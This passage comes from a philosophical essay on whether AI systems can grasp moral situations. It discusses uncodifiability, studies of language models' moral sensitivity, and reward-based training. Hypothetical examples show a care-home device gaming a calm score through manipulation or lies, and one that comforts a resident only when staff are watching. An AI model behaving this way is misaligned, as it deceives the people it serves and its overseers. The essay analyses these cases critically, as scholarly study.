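McDowell argues that a kind person's judgments can be consistent without a principle behind them, and he supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two and writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. He insists that he is going on as before. The examples he learned from fit his way of continuing as well as ours, and so does any formula, if he interprets it in his own way. So even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because training and a common way of life give them a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and kindness can be consistent on the same basis.

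Uncodifiability also applies to choosing between considerations. When Mrs Hobday asks her question, Carol has reasons to comfort her, to tell her the truth and to get the tea out before it is cold. No fixed ranking of these reasons gives the right answer every time. McDowell says that a virtuous person sees one consideration as the one to act on in a given case, and that explaining her action means helping others see the case as she did.

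Utilitarians will not accept this. They think that a single principle covers every case, and that a kind person who recoils from what it requires is mistaken. McDowell assumes that her reaction counts against the code. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised another objection in 2000. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, with a good deal of agreement. It is hard to see how they could do this if the acts that fall under a word had no pattern in common. McDowell could reply that there is a pattern, but only for those who share the relevant concerns.

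Neither side's position rules out a machine that judges as a kind person does. Uncodifiability means that no stated principles would let someone without any feel for kindness judge this way. A finite mechanism still could, since a kind person's brain is one. A network's weights are in a sense a very long formula, but nobody could learn what kindness requires by reading them. If people learn a pattern from examples, a network might learn it too, but it might instead learn a different pattern that fits the same examples, as Wittgenstein's pupil did.

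### Principles built into a system

In *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us About Moral Normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the relevance problem to ethics. They argue that people solve this problem all the time, and probably don't do it by running programmable rules over mental representations, because attempts to explain cognition that way keep failing on this problem. If people can master morality without such rules, then they can master it even if it doesn't reduce to exceptionless general principles. Horgan and Timmons treat this as support for the view that morality resists being systematised, not as proof.

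They allow that principles may still play a part. In an earlier paper, *Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment* (2007), they suggest that the information in a moral principle can be part of the standing structure of a person's mind and affect their judgments automatically, without the person stating it or calling it to mind. Similarly, native English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball" because the information about word order is part of how they produce sentences, even though most of them have never heard of a rule about it.

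Horgan and Timmons use this idea against Haidt's claim that people mostly invent their moral reasons afterwards. If a principle against frightening people is part of how Carol responds, she may be giving the real cause of what she did when she says "she was frightened", even though she didn't think of any principle at the time. The idea also helps with Dreyfus's regress, because a principle that is part of the mechanism doesn't need a further rule to apply it.

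Trained neural networks fit the idea of built-in content well in one respect, because their weights shape every output without appearing in any of them. Horgan developed the idea with John Tienson while the two were thinking about such networks. Some developers deliberately train stated principles into the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a written list of principles to rate a model's answers during training, and the model can then follow those principles without being given the list.

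When Horgan and Tienson denied that human thought follows programmable rules, they meant rules for handling representations, such as "if there is a promise, give it priority". The program that runs a language model contains only instructions for multiplying tables of numbers, so it doesn't contain rules of that kind. A more serious doubt is whether training gives the model a *moral* principle or something that usually goes along with one. A model that recommended the truth whenever the word "promise" appeared would seem to have the principle until it was given a case in which Mrs Hobday had released Carol from her promise. To have the principle, it would need to give the same answer when irrelevant facts change and a different one when relevant facts do. Researchers have to look at the model's answers to find out whether it does, because probes of its vectors don't show this.

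### Six models, lay people and philosophers

*Moral sensitivity* is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested it by asking six language models and human volunteers to advise the main character in a short story. Each respondent listed up to five features the character should consider, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else it would help to know. Other people then compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a machine, and chose the better one for each task.

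The first experiment used 12 published stories, including Heinz and the druggist, and 590 raters. The second used 12 new stories and 586 raters, and added answers from professional philosophers. The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent $i$ a score $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

The lay people's score is fixed at 0. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features and, in brackets, how often the formula implies that raters would prefer the model's answer to the lay answer. A dash means the difference from lay people was not statistically significant.

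| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying morally relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that standard tests overstate the models' ability because the test stories already single out the morally relevant features, which is the hardest part of the task.

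In one of the new stories, Ethan inspects homes for a cat rescue. The day is warm, it has rained, and he can hear a train and some dogs. At one home, the family's three children are thin and wear clothes with holes, boxes cover the floor, and the children try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who says not to tell anyone else. The word "neglect" never appears. The reader has to see that the story is about the children, and also that the family may simply be poor.

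The comparison between the experiments does not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, though. The new stories were also unfamiliar to the models, whereas the published ones may have been in their training data. GPT-4o had also rewritten the new stories to remove morally loaded words. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores. The effects are also modest, since even Claude's answers would win about four comparisons in ten.

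Kilov and colleagues collected four to six lay answers to each published story and used a similar procedure for the new ones. They kept only the best human answer to each story, chosen for its substance and for how full and persuasive its justifications were, but used the first answer each model gave. So the three models that did worse than the best of several people may still have done better than a typical person. The selection can't easily explain why the models' results fell, because the researchers selected human answers in both experiments, but it does make the models' results on the published stories more impressive.

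The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. This may mean that training in ethics does not improve moral sensitivity, as the Dreyfus brothers would have expected. But the philosophers' entry was the best of only three answers per story, and the raters were members of the public, who may not value what philosophers notice. The raters also disagreed a good deal. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent sided with the majority, while random choices by groups of eight to twelve raters would have produced a little over 60 per cent.

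### Material that should make no difference

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* examines noise from unrelated emotional material placed before a case, rather than from irrelevant facts within it. The study used 30 short narratives and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The narratives described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out events like a death in the family because those might excuse someone from a duty.

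In the main experiment, a model read a narrative and then chose between two actions, one of which followed a common moral rule while the other broke it. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the rule-following action as a share of the two,

$$\frac{p(a_{\text{follow}})}{p(a_{\text{follow}}) + p(a_{\text{violate}})}.$$

They included 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant narratives lowered this share by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The narratives had smaller effects on the other three models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-4.1.

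Llama's result may have little to do with mood, because pleasant and neutral narratives also lowered its share. Perhaps any extra text disrupts a model this small. Qwen behaved more as a person in a bad mood might. After an unpleasant narrative, the probability that it called other people's everyday actions wrong rose by over 20 points. GPT-4.1's judgments of others did not change significantly. Images had much weaker effects than text, and the largest average drop was about one point.

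Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made two of them more susceptible to it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning used the unpleasant experience to predict what the person in the story would do next. That is a sensible way to continue a story but a poor way to decide what is right, and a system trained to predict text can easily confuse the two.

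The study takes its human comparison from older psychology experiments, in which pleasant smells made shoppers more helpful and lawnmower noise made people less helpful. Some philosophers doubt that those experiments show what they seem to. The comparison also concerns only the direction of the effect. The results don't show whether models are more distractible than people, because the people could smell or hear the distraction and had a chance to help someone, while the models read a paragraph and picked a letter.

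### Context that should make a difference

A system could resist every distraction by ignoring context, so it also matters whether models respond when something relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 hard dilemmas, including one in which the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader, and varied them in three ways. A *consequentialist* variation spells out the good that breaking a moral rule would do. An *emotional* variation vividly describes the suffering that breaking it would relieve. A *relational* variation makes the people at risk close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages are now family.

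The researchers asked each of 22 models about every version 60 times, changing the wording of the question and the order of the options. They then calculated the shift

$$\mathrm{CPS} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{variation}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original}).$$

Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed the rules shifted about as much as the others, so how strictly a model follows rules in plain cases is a poor predictor of how it will respond to context.

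Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. People shifted in the same direction as the models and by similar amounts, but for different reasons. They responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5), and least to consequences (8.3). The average model responded most to consequences and least to relationships.

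Individual models' answers also shifted on different dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, the highest rate in the study's comparison of leading models from each developer. An older model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed on only 35 per cent, but its shifts in response to emotional variations matched people's more closely (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini). With 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of those reported for these models are that low.

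The human pattern isn't necessarily the correct one. The variations were supposed to leave the outcomes unchanged, so a consequentialist variation mostly states what was already at stake, and an emotional one makes it vivid. Someone who had fully grasped the original dilemma might have little reason to change their mind after reading either. Only the relational variation adds a new fact, and moral philosophers disagree about whether it should count. A judge who went easier on a defendant because he was her brother would be responding to context as people do, but she would still be doing wrong. The study shows that models respond to context and weigh it differently from people, but it can't show whose weighing is right.

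### Stability across a thousand cases

Asking people to rate moral answers is slow, and asking a language model to rate them assumes that the rater already has the ability being tested. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, avoid both problems by comparing a model's answers to different versions of the same case. If the versions don't differ in any morally relevant way, the model should find the same relevant features in each. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4 to cover 50 combinations of moral concerns in four settings, from family life to the treatment of outsiders.

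Eight models listed the relevant features of each case, first in its clean form and then with noise. There were five kinds of noise: the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant narratives from the study of distractors, irrelevant details added to the case itself, and an unrelated earlier conversation. The researchers then used a separate network to turn each listed feature into a vector, so that features with similar meanings have a high cosine. In outline, if $A$ is the list for the clean case and $B$ the list for the noisy one, the similarity is

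$$S(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b).$$

The researchers matched each feature in the clean list with its closest counterpart in the noisy list and averaged the scores. They also ran the comparison from the noisy list to the clean one, which makes a difference when one list is longer.

Even lists about unrelated cases overlap somewhat, since most mention harm, duty or trust. The researchers therefore compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the average similarity as that model's floor, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The average similarity between clean and noisy lists was between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the floor for every model and every kind of noise. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

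The noise did change how *many* features most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were dividing the same content differently, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to show a real change. A made-up example suggests that this is a serious possibility. Suppose a model lists five features of Carol's situation, including the promise. With noise added, it lists the other four again, each with a similarity of 0.90, but leaves out the promise, whose closest match is a feature about trust, at 0.60. The average similarity is $(4 \times 0.90 + 0.60)/5 = 0.84$, in the middle of the reported range. The score is still high even though the model has lost the one fact that makes Carol's answer a broken promise.

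Even perfect stability would not show that a model had found the right features. A model that answered every case with "the wellbeing of everyone involved, honesty and fairness" would be completely stable without being sensitive to what matters in each case, and so would one that missed the promise every time. Stability is still necessary, because a model that drops a relevant feature whenever someone mentions the weather can't be relied on to pick out what matters. Testing for stability also only works if the added material is in fact irrelevant. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and almost entirely agreed that it was.

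### Does the 2026 result overturn the 2025 one?

The MORPH-1K paper presents its result as more optimistic than earlier findings, including those of *Discerning What Matters*, which several of the same researchers wrote. The models it tested were also better. The 2025 experiments used systems such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while MORPH-1K used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others released in 2026, set to reason at length before answering. The 2025 scores are therefore not good evidence of what current models can't do.

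But the new result does not show that current models would pass the old test, because the task has also changed. In 2025, the researchers removed loaded words, so Ethan's story had few words to signal that it was about children at risk, and readers had to see that for themselves. For MORPH-1K, they kept only cases with plenty of moral vocabulary and preferred the clearest examples of each moral concern. When they added irrelevant details, they told GPT-5.4 to leave the existing wording alone. The noisy cases therefore still contain the words that signal what matters, and the model has to avoid being distracted from them.

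The two tests also measure different things. In the 2025 test, people judged whether a model's list was better than a human's. MORPH-1K measures whether a model's list resembles its earlier list. Kilov and colleagues rely on previous studies, in which models did well on clean cases, as evidence that the earlier list is good. A model whose lists were consistent but worse than human ones in people's judgment would do well on MORPH-1K and badly on the 2025 test.

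The results on distractors are also compatible. MORPH-1K used the same narratives that changed the small models' choices and found that large models still listed similar features. Better models and longer reasoning may explain the difference. But a model could also list the same features with and without a foul smell in the narrative and still choose differently, since listing what matters doesn't guarantee acting on it.

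A more demanding test would combine the two approaches, using cases where it is clear which changes should matter. One simple set could start with the care home story in which Carol comforts Mrs Hobday. Adding the weather should not change the model's account of what Carol is doing, but adding the promise should. If Mrs Hobday later released Carol from the promise while lucid, the account should change back. If she released Carol while mistaking her for someone else, the model should express uncertainty or ask a question. People could agree on these answers without agreeing about whether Carol ought to keep the promise. If a model got many such sets right, in plain words and with distractions, it would be hard to explain its answers as reactions to the word "promise".

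### What written cases leave untested

The roadmap in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues (2026) calls for tests of this general kind. It identifies a *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without responding to the considerations themselves. It also points out that many moral and non-moral considerations bear on a single decision, and that reasonable people in different cultures weigh them differently. It proposes combining tests that try to expose imitation with tests that look for positive signs of competence.

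Existing studies rarely do this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but three used fixed sets of cases, and only five included anything other than text. Just three examined whether a model can tell that it needs more information, which the Dreyfus brothers thought an expert looks for first. Nearly half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the justification produced the verdict. Without such a check, a model's good reasons might be made up after the verdict, as Haidt thinks people's are.

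By the survey's count, only one study gave models a stream of raw information and left them to find what was morally relevant in it. That study used text adventure games, where a player moves through rooms and most of what happens has no moral significance. Snoswell and colleagues say that giving a model a packaged case does 99 per cent of the work for it. The figure is rhetorical, but written cases do come packaged, as Kilov and colleagues explain in an appendix. The writer of a case leaves out irrelevant details, chooses verbs like "steal" and ends with a question about what to do. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so a detail seems important merely because it is included.

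This gives a defender of premise 2 a good reply to the experiments. The people who wrote the cases, and the people whose writing the models learned from, were immersed in situations and recorded what stood out to them. On this view, a model that finds the promise in a one-paragraph story has relied on someone else's sense of what matters. The ability may have come from other people in this way, but that does not show that the model lacks it, since Carol also learned what to notice from other people. The reply does suggest that models will have trouble in situations where nobody has already picked out what matters.

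Every experiment described here also told the models, in some way, that they were facing a moral question. Nobody tells Carol this when Mrs Hobday speaks while she is taking round the tea, and part of Carol's sensitivity is noticing that the situation calls for a moral response. Researchers could test this by giving a model the forty-page file with a routine job, such as writing a handover note for a new assistant, and checking whether the note mentions the promise. Leaving it out would be a failure that no list of features could reveal. A model that included it would have picked out the promise without any hint that ethics was involved, although it would still have relied on someone else's judgment that the promise was worth writing down.

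## Reward and having something at stake

A model could find the promise in Mrs Hobday's file and put it in the handover note without caring whether anyone kept it. Carol probably does care. This difference suggests a more specific version of premise 2, that only a being with something at stake can be immersed in a situation. Developers train AI systems with rewards, which look a little like a stake. The usual reply is that a reward is only a number, which is different from caring. Knowing what that number does in training helps in judging the reply.

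### What reward does to a system

In *reinforcement learning*, the family of training methods that use reward, researchers call a system's way of behaving its *policy* and write it $\pi$. For each situation, the policy gives a probability to everything the system might do. Training looks for a policy with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the discounted total reward that a system gets on average when it follows the policy $\pi$. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is the same discount on later rewards as in the actor-critic formula. The symbol $\sum$ means that the discounted rewards are added up, and $\mathbb{E}$ means that the total is averaged over everything that depends on chance, including the system's own random choices. If a system gets a reward of 1 at each of three steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its total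 is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$.

Developers who train a language model on ratings usually give one reward for a whole answer, so the sum of rewards has a single term.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer $y$ a number $R(y)$ that fits these choices. They typically use the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, so an answer that raters prefer 73 per cent of the time should score one point more than its rival.
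3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model trained on the score alone can end up producing odd text that happens to score well. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, the best possible policy is

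$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by an amount that depends only on its reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore stay in the same proportion as before.

### Rewarding Mrs Hobday's calm

Suppose the care home puts a talking device built on a language model in the lounge where Mrs Hobday asks for her dead husband. The developers reward it only for how calm she is ten minutes after it answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives invented figures for three answers, with $\beta = 2$. In the last column, the developers also subtract 4 points from the reward for any answer that contains a false statement.

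| Answer | Calm | Before training | Trained on calm | Trained on calm and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort: "He isn't here just now. How did you two meet?" | 8 | 45% | 73% | 92% |
| Manipulation: "He'll come at six, but only if you stop asking." | 8 | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| Blunt truth: "Ron died nine years ago." | 2 | 40% | 3% | 4% |

A device that always comforted Mrs Hobday and one that always manipulated her would both average 8, so the reward for calm gives training no reason to favour either. Comfort is still three times as common as manipulation after training, but only because it was three times as common before. If the original model had leaned towards manipulation, the trained one would too. (Real training only approximates the formula, so chance can also tip the balance.)

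The honesty term deals with the lie about six o'clock but not with manipulation that uses true sentences. If the night staff really do get annoyed with residents who keep asking, the device can tell Mrs Hobday so. She goes quiet, the device scores 8, and the percentages return to those in the fourth column. A check on literal truth also passes "He isn't here just now" in the home where everyone uses those words to mean that a husband will be back for supper. If the device had promised Mrs Hobday the truth about Ron, the comforting answer would break that promise and still get full marks.

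The honesty term also deducts points for a lie without ruling it out, so a lie can still score highest. On a bad afternoon, comfort might bring Mrs Hobday only to 3, while the lie brings her to 8. After the deduction, the lie scores 4, so training pushes towards it. The developers could raise the deduction, rule out lies altogether, or add terms for threats and promises. Each term would fix something, but only if someone thought to add it.

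Human raters might do better, since many of them would recognise a threat when they read one. Shakeri has a different objection to ratings. He argues that training on the preferences of anonymous raters penalises anything abrasive or idiosyncratic, until the model speaks in the averaged voice of the public, which Heidegger calls *das Man*, "the they". The formula supports part of this complaint, but it can amplify the majority's preference rather than average everyone's. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a gentle evasion to the truth, the original model was equally likely to give either, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, so the model gives residents the evasion about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the truth.

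Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, gives a starker example of a measure that fails. A computer looks after a patient, and its developers define success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a machine that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would realize that the sound no longer showed the patient was alive, and would rush to check on them. Spivak concludes that no particular objective covers everything a carer is answerable to. This is a good reason to think that earning a reward is different from caring, but it doesn't settle whether a system trained by reward could also come to care.

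### Haugeland on giving a damn

In 1979, the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) reconstructs the argument behind the remark. Haugeland thought that understanding a sentence requires a good deal that lies outside it. In one of his examples, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader has to know something about raincoats to tell that "it" refers to the coat rather than the tub. Readers of a mystery novel also need a sense of the whole plot to tell which remarks are clues.

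Programs of the time did badly at this, but Lemelin accepts that language models now do it well. ChatGPT, for example, gets the raincoat right and explains why. The remaining requirement is one Haugeland called *existential holism*. He claimed that only someone who cares about who they are, over a life as a whole, can care about things like guilt, folly and self-respect, and that only such a being can really read. Course notes from Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* use embarrassment to explain this. The events in some stories make sense only as a blow to someone's sense of themselves, so a translator who did not understand embarrassment would not know what those stories were about.

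Carol's broken promise is an example. If the daughter says "You promised her", the remark stings because Carol thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word. Haugeland's view implies that a system with no such concern for itself could connect the words "promise" and "betrayed" but would not know what was wrong.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that Haugeland has not shown that a system must simulate this kind of personal involvement to understand it, and that even if it must, it could simulate the involvement without having it. The first point matters more here. A con man who preys on lonely widows may understand their loneliness better than their children do, although he doesn't care about them at all. Understanding what matters to someone therefore does not require caring about that person. A defender of Haugeland can answer that the con man knows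 what loneliness is from his own life, which can go well or badly. Like Amy's answer about Heinz, this leaves open whether a system could learn what loneliness is second-hand.

Lemelin would reject this division. He distinguishes *additive* views, on which caring is one more component on top of language and common sense, from his own *transformative* view, on which caring changes what all the other abilities are. On his view, a model that explains the raincoat sentence hasn't begun to understand, let alone achieved most of what understanding requires. But he grants that models now often seem to do as well as people with such sentences, so no result on them could count for or against his view. The argument then depends on what Haugeland meant by caring, and *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (2017), a sympathetic treatment, says that Haugeland never gave a clear account of the commitment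 central to it.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that people can tell what they are told to do from what they ought to do, and can refuse. A computer, he says, can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a person who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule.

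The trouble is that this applies a standard to computers that Haugeland rejects elsewhere in the same interview. John Searle had argued that a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols doesn't understand Chinese, so a computer doesn't either. Haugeland answers that nobody expected the *processor* to understand Chinese, only the whole system of which it is a part. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that the chips running a language model cannot refuse to multiply numbers. Carol's neurons cannot refuse to fire. If the model as a whole declines an instruction to frighten a resident, one has to ask what the refusal depends on. It might depend on a few alarming words in the instruction, or on what the instruction would do to her. (Whether a refusal of the better sort would be a moral act is discussed in "When an output counts as a moral act".)

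### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's idea and distinguished *reckoning* from *judgment*. He summarised the distinction in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations, and he counts what both older rule-based programs and today's neural networks do as reckoning, however well they do it. Judgment is a practised ability to deliberate with an open mind and act in ways that suit the circumstances. He thinks it requires *commitment to the world*, by which he means treating the world, rather than one's representation of it, as the authority on whether one is right.

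Smith gives the example of seeming to see his cup of coffee jump two inches into the air. He would not believe what he saw. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk or that there had been an earthquake, and he would try to find out. He knows that cups don't do that, so he treats the apparent event as a sign that he has made a mistake. Sometimes the mistake is in how he has *registered* the situation, which is Smith's word for dividing the world into objects and properties, and he needs to describe it differently.

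Something similar could happen in the lounge. One afternoon the device measures Mrs Hobday's calm at 10, her first perfect score. She hasn't asked about Ron, and her tea is cold. The score would worry Carol, who would check whether Mrs Hobday was ill and see that "calm" was the wrong word for what was happening. Recording this as a success would put the score ahead of Mrs Hobday's wellbeing.

Much of this is behaviour, and developers can build some of it. Aircraft computers already compare several sensors and reject a reading that conflicts with the others. It would be harder to build a system that could detect when its whole way of describing a case was wrong, but researchers could test for that too, for example by checking whether the device alerted staff that its calm score had become misleading. Smith requires more than behaviour. In a passage quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell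 Smith and the Promise of AI*, he says that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". The system must also be vulnerable to real threats. Mitchell, a computer scientist, agrees that nothing matters to current chatbots, because they have no self for which anything is at stake, though she presents this as her own view rather than something she can prove.

Smith has a good reason for wanting more than a set of checks. Not everything important can be put into an instruction, and he thinks this is why people leave children in the care of adults. A child left in charge who lets a disaster happen may protest that he did everything he was told. People who don't care tend to check only what they were told to check, but often this is because checking is tiring and they would rather be doing something else. A machine need not have either reason to stop, so the carelessness of indifferent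 people is only weak evidence that an indifferent machine would be careless.

Smith also expects judgment to be fair, or "dispassionate", which is in some tension with having something at stake. A magistrate who owns shares in the company on trial has to withdraw from the case because she has a stake in the verdict. Carol has stakes too when Mrs Hobday asks her question, including six cups of tea to deliver and a manager who complains when they are late, and these make her answer worse. Smith can say that the magistrate should care about getting the verdict right without caring which side wins. That seems correct, but it means that good judgment depends on caring about the right thing rather than on being vulnerable.

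The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that Smith's standard is highly idealized, even for human beings. Smith admits that people often fall short of it, but he takes comfort that they still criticise one another for doing so, since this shows they haven't forgotten the standard. Pamuk doesn't find this reassuring. If people seldom use their capacity for judgment, merely having it is a poor reason to insist that a person make every important decision. She would want to know how often people judge well, how often the machine errs, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) gives such comparisons less weight, and takes Haugeland's remark as the reason not to trust software with matters of life and death.

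Pamuk also points out that ideas of intelligence have changed before. People once saw feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but came to think of calculation as mindless after machines could do it. And some respectable moral theories do not recognise Smith's distinction. Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best consequences, so for them, working out what is right is a kind of reckoning.

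Her objection is mostly about which decisions to give to machines, and Smith could accept her comparisons and still say that a machine that made fewer mistakes than a person had no judgment. But the objection also raises a problem for premise 2, which is about what it takes to grasp a moral situation. Ordinary people do that all the time. When Carol hears that Mrs Hobday is lonely, she is not holding her whole way of describing the world to account. If Smith's standard is so high that Carol usually fails it, it is a standard for wisdom, and a being could fall short of it and still grasp many situations.

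### Uncertainty and ambiguity

Drawing on Heidegger, Shakeri argues that even successful neural networks treat everything as something to calculate, including what ought not to be calculated. He thinks methods for making a model fairer or better at reporting its uncertainty don't change this, because they turn fairness and uncertainty into further quantities.

He supports the claim by contrasting *uncertainty*, which probabilities can express, with *ambiguity*. Ambiguity calls for judgment, stakes and care, because the options may have no common measure and someone has to commit to one of them. If Carol cannot remember whether Mrs Hobday released her from the promise, she is uncertain, and a note in the file could settle the matter. If she knows that the promise stands and how badly the truth will hurt, she may still face an ambiguity about what to do that no note would settle.

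Part of the contrast affects behaviour. If a language model leaned 60 per cent towards comforting Mrs Hobday and 40 per cent towards telling her the truth, and the program picked its words partly by chance, it might comfort her on Monday and tell her on Tuesday that Ron was dead. That would be worse than doing either consistently. A person who commits herself to keeping the promise tells the daughter, warns the other staff, and gives the same answer the next day unless something has changed. Researchers could check whether an AI agent with a memory does these things, and a developer could make it more consistent. But Shakeri also has in mind feeling the weight of the decision, which no test of consistency would reveal.

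Shakeri claims that the lack of care explains some failures too. One example is a hospital algorithm that reduces costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. Engineers would say that someone gave it the wrong objective. Shakeri accepts this but adds that the algorithm could never have questioned whether it should be minimising costs. By contrast, a middle manager who runs staff schedules through an algorithm may feel that something is deeply wrong even as she does it. The example works well for a program whose only information about patients is what they cost, but less well for a language model, which can raise the objection if someone describes the scheme to it. Shakeri could reply that the model only produces the words of an objection, but then he could no longer use the failure to raise one as evidence that care is missing.

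The manager's unease doesn't help the patients much either if she carries on. Shakeri concedes that people and institutions often behave like the algorithm, but says the difference lies in what is possible for them. The manager's unease matters morally because it could lead her to stop, so the comparison should consider whether a machine could stop, and for what reasons.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

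Shakeri writes that an AI system minimises its loss (the error score that training reduces) as "its entire being". This is wrong about a language model in ordinary use, which receives no reward. Loss and reward shaped the model during training, but it does not follow that the finished model is trying to get a low loss or a high reward.

Reward can cause a system to behave in certain ways without being the system's goal. Suppose three devices finish training in the care home with identical records. The first has only a habit of saying gentle things to people who ask for someone absent. The second aims to settle Mrs Hobday, and tries something else when she stays upset. The third aims to get a high calm reading. The same rewards could have produced any of them, because in training the gentle words settled her and settling her raised the reading.

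Telling these devices apart requires a case where the sensor reading no longer matches how calm Mrs Hobday is. Suppose the sensor jams at 8 while she is crying. The habitual device repeats its line, and the device that aims at her calm changes its approach. The device that aims at the reading already has it, so it leaves her alone. It might comfort her anyway if it could tell that the staff were watching, so a single trial would not be enough. This test doesn't show that the device that changed its approach cares about her in the way that Carol might. But that device is responding to her rather than to its reward, and the claim that a trained system can only ever pursue reward is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

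Human concern for others was also shaped by something like reward. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people use contraception and love adopted children. Upbringing works partly through approval. Carol may have become kind because her mother praised her for it, but that doesn't mean she wants praise from Mrs Hobday. So knowing that reward shaped a system doesn't settle what, if anything, the system now values. The same training could also leave a system with only the habit of acting kindly, so the comparison supports neither side.

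Shakeri considers a version of this objection. Some neuroscientists hold that brains too are constantly minimising an error, so animals might also be optimisers. He replies that a zebra minimises error as a creature that can die, and that its mortality gives its fear of predators weight. He quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who compares emotions to the value function of reinforcement learning (the estimate of future reward described under "Moral judgment as skilled response"). Sutskever mentions patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly over small decisions. Shakeri says they do so because nothing matters to them, and he takes this as support for his view that a machine has only the function of emotion, while people also have its substance, which is mortality. But these patients are mortal too, so if nothing matters to them, mortality is not enough to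 make things matter. What they have lost looks much more like the function of emotion.

Shakeri's mathematical argument is no stronger. He says that researchers use the discount $\gamma$ to keep the sum of rewards finite, not to represent death, so the system has "infinite lives" and calculates without stakes. Yet the discounted sum equals the average undiscounted total for a system that has a probability $1 - \gamma$ of being switched off for good after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that system would last 100 steps on average. The same formula describes both a system that runs forever but gives less weight to later rewards and one that may be switched off after any step, so we can't tell from the formula whether a system has anything to lose. When a language model gets a single reward for a whole answer, the discount has no effect.

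### A body, a life or a goal that can fail

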